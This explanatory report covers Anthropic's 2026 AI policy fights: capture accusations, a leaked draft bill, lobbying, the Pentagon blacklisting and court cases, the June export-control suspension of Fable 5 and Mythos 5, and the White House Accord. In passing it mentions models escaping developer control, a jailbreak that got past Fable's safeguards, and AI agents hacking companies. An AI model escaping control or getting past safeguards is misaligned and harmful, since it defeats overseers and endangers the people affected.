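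AI Central observed that these measures match Anthropic's commercial position, nearly perfectly in the case of distillation, since the rule would stop competitors from copying Claude cheaply. Testing is a less simple case. An open model would have more trouble passing the same test, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it afterwards, whereas the developer of a closed model can repair or withdraw it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argued that no law can both let people publish any open model and prevent catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. If he is right, the unequal burden reflects a real difference in danger, though Anthropic would still profit from it.

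Anthropic's proposals also conflict with each other. The June framework exempts companies based on their revenue and spending, while Amodei's July proposal exempts models based on their capability. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that cheaply trained an open model as good as Claude would have no duties under the June framework but would face mandatory tests under the July proposal. Sacks's charge is strongest in this case, because this start-up is the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. But an exemption is also hardest to justify here, because a model that could help build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whatever its developer's finances.

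### "A DMV for AI"

The argument about capture turned to Amodei himself in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast that several people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026) reported the exchange for Fortune in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Baker took the remark as evidence that Amodei envisioned only Anthropic and the government deciding who could use very powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

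Amodei answered Baker at length on X on 15 August but did not deny the remark himself, as Sacks quickly pointed out. According to a copy of Baker's post archived by the newsletter The Code, Baker had by then thanked someone for "setting the record straight" but insisted that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story. The claim is second-hand and the denial came from a company spokeswoman, so it is weak evidence about what Amodei wants.

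Sacks's more substantial objection was to a body modelled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei supported it. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, Sacks said self-regulation was a "total fig leaf" for a government agency that would test and approve models before release. He called this agency a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line, as drugs and aircraft wait years for approval, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

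Those last two predictions are hard to reconcile. If only the largest developers have to queue, the delay falls on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and smaller companies can catch up. The queue would protect Anthropic only if it delayed new competitors more than it delayed Anthropic. That could happen if the agency gave the big companies priority, or if a start-up crossed the threshold and could not survive a few months without sales. Sacks didn't explain which he expected.

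Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or capability. He rejected what he called a Silicon Valley shorthand in which all regulation means capture. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes him as writing that many people see regulation as "something that constrains corporate power". He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models take so much computing to train and run, but denied that only one or a few companies would be left. Sacks answered that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. He also wrote that he considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", whereas Amodei considers it "too powerful to distribute".

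Kahn sided with Amodei. He wrote that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they face food safety rules that big chains can probably meet more easily. The comparison makes Amodei's proposal look less restrictive than it is, because a restaurant doesn't need approval for each new dish. Aircraft certification is closer to what Amodei proposed, and few companies make large aircraft, though the cost of designing one would keep most newcomers out even without certification.

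Similarly, a newcomer to AI would need far more money for chips than for compliance. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. If complying with safety rules cost $20 million a year, which is an invented figure, it would take about 45,000 years to cost as much. Even if the real figure were a hundred times higher, it would take about 450 years.

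### The draft bill that leaked in October

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the company told Reuters that the bill put the Advanced AI Framework into legislative form. The bill contained three provisions relevant to the charge of regulatory capture.

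The first concerns the power to block a model. The government could use it only if there were a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so. Anthropic had a direct interest in this restriction, because in June the government had forced it to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks.

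The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

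An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most direct incentive to approve a model, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

Sacks had predicted an agency that would crush small competitors, but the people most upset by the draft complained that it was too gentle on Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspected that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government being too weak to enforce rules against anyone. He thought the draft looked like a bill written by opponents of regulation. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad".

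They compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced that summer. That bill also overrides state laws, but it gives officials stronger powers to write new rules and to order an emergency shutdown. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more forgiving. He called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its provisions on continuing audits and auditors' access to information. He also saw a respectable reason for the weaker powers, because a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse the stronger ones.

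### How did Anthropic defend the draft?

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly to four criticisms. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply and objected to most of it.

Cimino wrote that any override of state laws should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and should come only with a very strong federal standard. The draft already let states legislate on child protection and whistleblowers, and it kept their liability law. Cimino promised to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was not a very strong standard, so by Cimino's own principle Congress should not use it to override any state laws.

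Cimino said the power to block models needed protection against abuse, and compared it to the emergency powers that courts have over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that a frontier model can cause irreversible damage, so the government should suspend the model first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. That seems to conflict with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency, and lawyers would probably dispute which clause prevailed. The June withdrawal had come under export controls.

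Cimino wrote that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from existing California law, but he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz complained that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have met them. Other parts of the draft would have applied to that attack, since Cimino said companies would have to report any model that escaped its confinement and gained access to outside systems. The thresholds are also low compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in harm that Amodei feared in September from a swarm of hijacked computers. The word "imminent" may be the bigger obstacle, because it is hard to prove to a judge that a disaster is close when nobody has seen one like it.

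Finally, Cimino answered the complaint that Anthropic had ignored the summer's incidents. The draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz acknowledged was a big improvement on earlier bills. Anthropic was still working on ways to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators and on how government could slow the whole industry. Six weeks later, Amodei's November principles went well beyond the draft on both training and state law. The leaked text therefore shows what Anthropic was willing to offer Congress in October, not what it would most like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought even this offer was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given the state laws it would cancel.

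Of all Anthropic's proposals, the draft bill comes closest to capture as Stigler understood it. Anthropic wrote a bill that would regulate it, shared the text privately with a few congressional offices, and limited both the states and the officials who could act against the company. Noah (2026) had warned the month before, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the draft would benefit all large developers by lightening their supervision, and it does little to keep small ones out.

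### Lobbying, donations and shares

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as in the comparison period, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, each a company record, although Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that Nvidia uses a different accounting method. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying spending is growing fast but, at about one dollar for every $8,000 of revenue, is not unusual for a company of its size.

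Anthropic gave much more to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. It donated $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026). The opposing super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on congressional races that year, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The super PAC's backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz.

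Despite that headline, Anthropic had barred its first gift from being used to influence federal elections, Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither the company nor the group had corrected the many reports to the contrary. Transformer thought the confusion probably helped the safety campaign, because politicians believed it had more money for elections than it did. The July gift came with a similar restriction. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter (Hindustan Times, *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*). Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that another founder, Tom Brown,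 had begun donating to Republican causes.

The November share listing raised the financial stakes far above these sums. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Anthropic's finances give this argument some support. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate its $895 billion in commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so a cheap substitute that forced prices down would be a serious threat.

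But those commitments also give Anthropic a strong reason to oppose anything that slows its models down, because it must pay for the computing power even if a regulator delays the product meant to cover the bill. Mowshowitz concluded from the listing document that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does. That is understandable, since a company that stops alone loses customers, but it means Anthropic has promised to bear the most expensive part of its programme only when its competitors do too. Mowshowitz also found that the founders will keep control through a special share, so ordinary shareholders can't easily make them adopt or abandon a costly policy.

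Anthropic's lobbying has already done it some political harm. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company's lobbying against the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 angered White House staff, who came to see it as an obstacle. Most other technology companies were trying to win the administration's favour at the time, and a business that thought only of its next contract would probably have done the same.

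Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic is sincere and that its sincerity has also been profitable by helping it recruit. This is plausible, and it makes Anthropic's sincere motives almost impossible to separate from its commercial ones.

### Why can't self-interest settle the matter?

Suppose a rule would make Anthropic money. The company might then support it whether or not it was good policy, so its support tells an official very little. One can write this as

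odds that the rule is sound, after Anthropic supports it = odds before × P(support if sound) / P(support if unsound).

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An official who then rejects the rule because Anthropic profits from it, or accepts it because Anthropic is an expert, is wrongly treating the company's support as evidence about the rule. If the rule would cost the company money, the fraction is larger. If Anthropic is three times as likely to support a costly rule when it is sound as when it is unsound, its support triples the odds that the rule is sound.

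By this reasoning, Anthropic's support for letting a court halt its internal use of a model deserves some weight, since Anthropic would suffer if a judge used that power. Its support for action against distillation and its wish to stop other agencies from suspending models deserve almost none. Judging those measures requires other evidence. Bullock supplied some for the limit on agencies by pointing to the danger of a hostile president, which exists regardless of Anthropic.

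Anthropic's opponents also have financial interests, so their arguments warrant the same skepticism. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts chips, Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that state laws could burden, and Sacks's firm is an investor too. If a financial interest disqualified an argument, almost nobody who knows the industry could take part in the debate. Whether the chip controls are worthwhile depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how soon powerful AI arrives, regardless of which companies profit.

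## How did the quarrel turn into government action in 2026?

In 2025 administration officials mostly just criticized Anthropic, but in 2026 the government also used its legal powers against the company. It blacklisted Anthropic as a risk to the military's supply chain in February and March, and in June it barred foreigners from using the company's two strongest models. Officials don't seem to have cited Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027 as a reason for either step. The government also cooperated with Anthropic that year, sometimes within weeks of attacking it.

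| Event in 2026 | Reason officials gave | Other motives the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting, February–March | Anthropic refused contract terms, and the Pentagon no longer trusted it | Anger at public criticism, party politics |
| White House talks, April | Possible cooperation on the Mythos model | Agencies' need for its cybersecurity skills |
| Restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | National security | None proven |
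| White House Accord, September | Safe development and public trust | Pressure after AI agents hacked companies |

### A contract for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time the Pentagon did not object. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

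The trouble began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

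Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence.

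Amodei (2026) refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets without a human might one day be critical to American defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

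Neither argument relies on a particular date for the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei bases his objection to autonomous weapons largely on the weakness of today's models, so it would become less persuasive as models improved.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have constrained the military little in practice, and the real disagreement was over who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had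 sought any control over military operations beyond its usage policy.

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are not strictly contradictory, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But an official who seriously feared sabotage by a supplier would be unlikely to force it to keep providing the software.

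### Why did the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic?

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, and of wanting veto power over military operations. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time its members give.)

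The formal letter that followed on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Michael had explained the decision in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth announced it. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for an approval role in operations. He wrote that it grew further when the company used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and when one of its executives questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael's reasons concern a contract and a quarrel over publicity. The Pentagon's file on the decision also contained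 *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away, but the passages Lin cites from it are about "bright red lines" for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The government's lawyers argued that safety advocacy could not have caused the Pentagon's action, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract terms. They had a legal reason to argue this, since the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions. But the timing supports them at least on the forecast, which Anthropic had published a year before the Pentagon acted and four months before receiving its Pentagon agreement.

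Party politics is harder to rule out. Trump's post is openly partisan, and Amodei told employees in a leaked internal memo that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company did not support Trump. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email suggests the Pentagon would have kept Anthropic as a supplier despite its politics if the company had accepted the right terms.

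### Two courts and two statutes

The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to businesses as well as its Pentagon contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and it estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. On 9 March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in California and one in Washington, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

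The law at issue in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 with foreign attacks on the military's computer systems in mind. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

To succeed on free speech, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the penalties, and Lin found direct evidence of this in the posts by Trump and Hegseth and in Michael's complaints about the press. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. She thought it failed to do so, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any talk of a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after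 newspapers had reported the dispute. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Lin thought Michael's email also supported retaliation, since officials seemed willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company in public, though the email also looks like evidence that the contract was what mattered.

By August the government had also dropped most of its technical case. Michael had warned of hidden back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of a war. But Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

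The law at issue in Washington is broader. It covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation, hostile or not, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that largely sides with the Pentagon. On 8 April the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed one company's financial loss against the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

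The same court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorized and necessary. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

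The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision, but the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted against Anthropic. Lin, in California, thought it had punished the company for speaking out. According to PJ Media, the Washington majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms, and so rejected the free-speech claim.

Joel Thayer made the best general case for the Pentagon after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do and Amodei had offered to help with, but a poor reason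 to forbid a contractor to use Claude for non-military work.

The Pentagon ended up with roughly the narrow ban. It may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

### Mythos and the April talks

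Trump had written in February that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos, its new model, available for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials in several agencies. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. Anthropic told the court that the talks were "productive and constructive", and the government did not dispute this. Lin cites press reports from about the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started to deploy it.

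To want Mythos, officials only had to believe that a model available that month was very good at finding security flaws, whatever they thought about Nobel-level AI in 2027. Their interest is still evidence that the government was not simply taking political revenge, because a government that wanted nothing to do with Anthropic would have left Mythos to others. Lin noted that the government never explained why it would work so closely with a company it called an intolerable risk.

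### Why did the government restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence for particular goods. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

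Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and Mythos 5 was a more capable version for cybersecurity. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night.

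The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company said someone had asked Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known weaknesses. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow gap in its safeguards, no frontier company could release a new one.

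If that description is accurate, the order was out of proportion to the danger, and it is hard to see why it applied only to Anthropic. But the description comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials may also have believed Amodei's warnings about the dangers of models like Mythos. Given those warnings, Anthropic had little reason to be surprised by a strong government reaction to a reported hole in the safeguards.

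The June order was the government action in 2026 most closely connected to Anthropic's safety warnings. It resembled the power to block dangerous models that Amodei was asking Congress to give the government that month. In its protest, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have such a power, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government issued the order without a hearing or published criteria.

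The two sides settled quickly. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments that included actively looking for security risks and dealing with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the models came back with extra restrictions meant to address the government's concerns.

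Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. During that time, his department worked rather like the licensing agency that Sacks would mock in August as a "DMV for AI", except that nobody had written down what a model had to do to pass.

### The memo about the "AI-doom pipeline"

Anthropic's opponents returned to its ideas in September. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO*, reported for Axios on a memo that had begun to circulate in the White House that week. An unnamed political adviser to Trump, who did not work for the White House, had written it. The memo is evidence of what people near the president wanted him to think, but it was not a government document.

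The memo claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and described it as a fringe, cult-like movement whose followers care more about foreigners than citizens, more about shrimp than families, and more about possible machine minds than Americans. It listed Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and also named his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety. It called these ties "the Anthropic knot".

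Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers he is not a member. These denials concern a label, and the family tie is real, but the memo's argument is mostly guilt by association. Its author brought up abortion, veganism and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried without directly tying the moral issues to Amodei.

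Even if effective altruists had invented every worry about AI, that would not show whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027 or whether it will be dangerous. The memo had a political purpose. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered Amodei an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety, and the midterm elections were approaching. Dislike of the movement went beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

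Some of the hostility was personal. Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Trump still had dinner with Amodei in September.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the Axios story, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of control that the one-page text asks of each company:

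- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop common standards, and the text leaves open whether the government will turn them into law. Trump also told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

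Trump was considering Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Trump anuncia acordo sobre autorregulação da IA com apoio de gigantes* (2026). On 4 October he named Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton, whose job is to look for threats, followed Sacks, who had wanted companies to have more freedom.

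Trump did not sound more worried in public. Two days after Amodei called for slower development in September, Trump rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These positions are consistent with the Trump administration's order stopping a model in June. A president who considers himself the guardrail can stop a model by order and still oppose a law that restricts when he may do so.

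Congress was more open to legislation. Curi and Caputo called concern about AI safety bipartisan, and the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties. But Anthropic was still asking for a federal law at the end of November.

### Did officials accept Anthropic's premise?

Some evidence suggests that officials came to act as if very powerful AI were near. They controlled access to a commercial model as they would the export of sensitive military technology. Hegseth considered invoking a law for wartime necessities to secure the use of Claude. Trump put the intelligence chief in charge of the subject and got the largest developers to agree to controls against biological and chemical risks, long after his advisers had dismissed such fears as hype.

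But all of these steps would also make sense to an official who didn't expect powerful AI until 2040. Claude was already useful to the military, Mythos could already find security flaws, and AI agents had broken into companies before the accord. None of the measures had a deadline comparable to the 50 gigawatts by 2027 that Anthropic had requested. The government's use of "super intelligence" is weak evidence of what it expects AI to become, because it now uses the term for all AI. The administration also continued to allow some chip sales to China, which would be strange if it expected a decisive technology within a year or so. It seems more likely that the government was reacting to what models could already do than planning for a forecast.

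Some of what officials did resembled remedies Anthropic had proposed. The accord's outside auditors are similar to the evaluators Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier, though he wanted evaluators to have nearly as much access as an employee. In June officials used a power to block models, though Congress had not yet created such a power. They did not take up his proposals for mandatory testing, a waiting period between models or a coordinated slowdown, and they left the accord voluntary.

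On 3 December officials met the signatories, who agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a dangerous model reports to a committee of the company's own board. A proposal Amodei made three days earlier would let a government agency stop the model's training.
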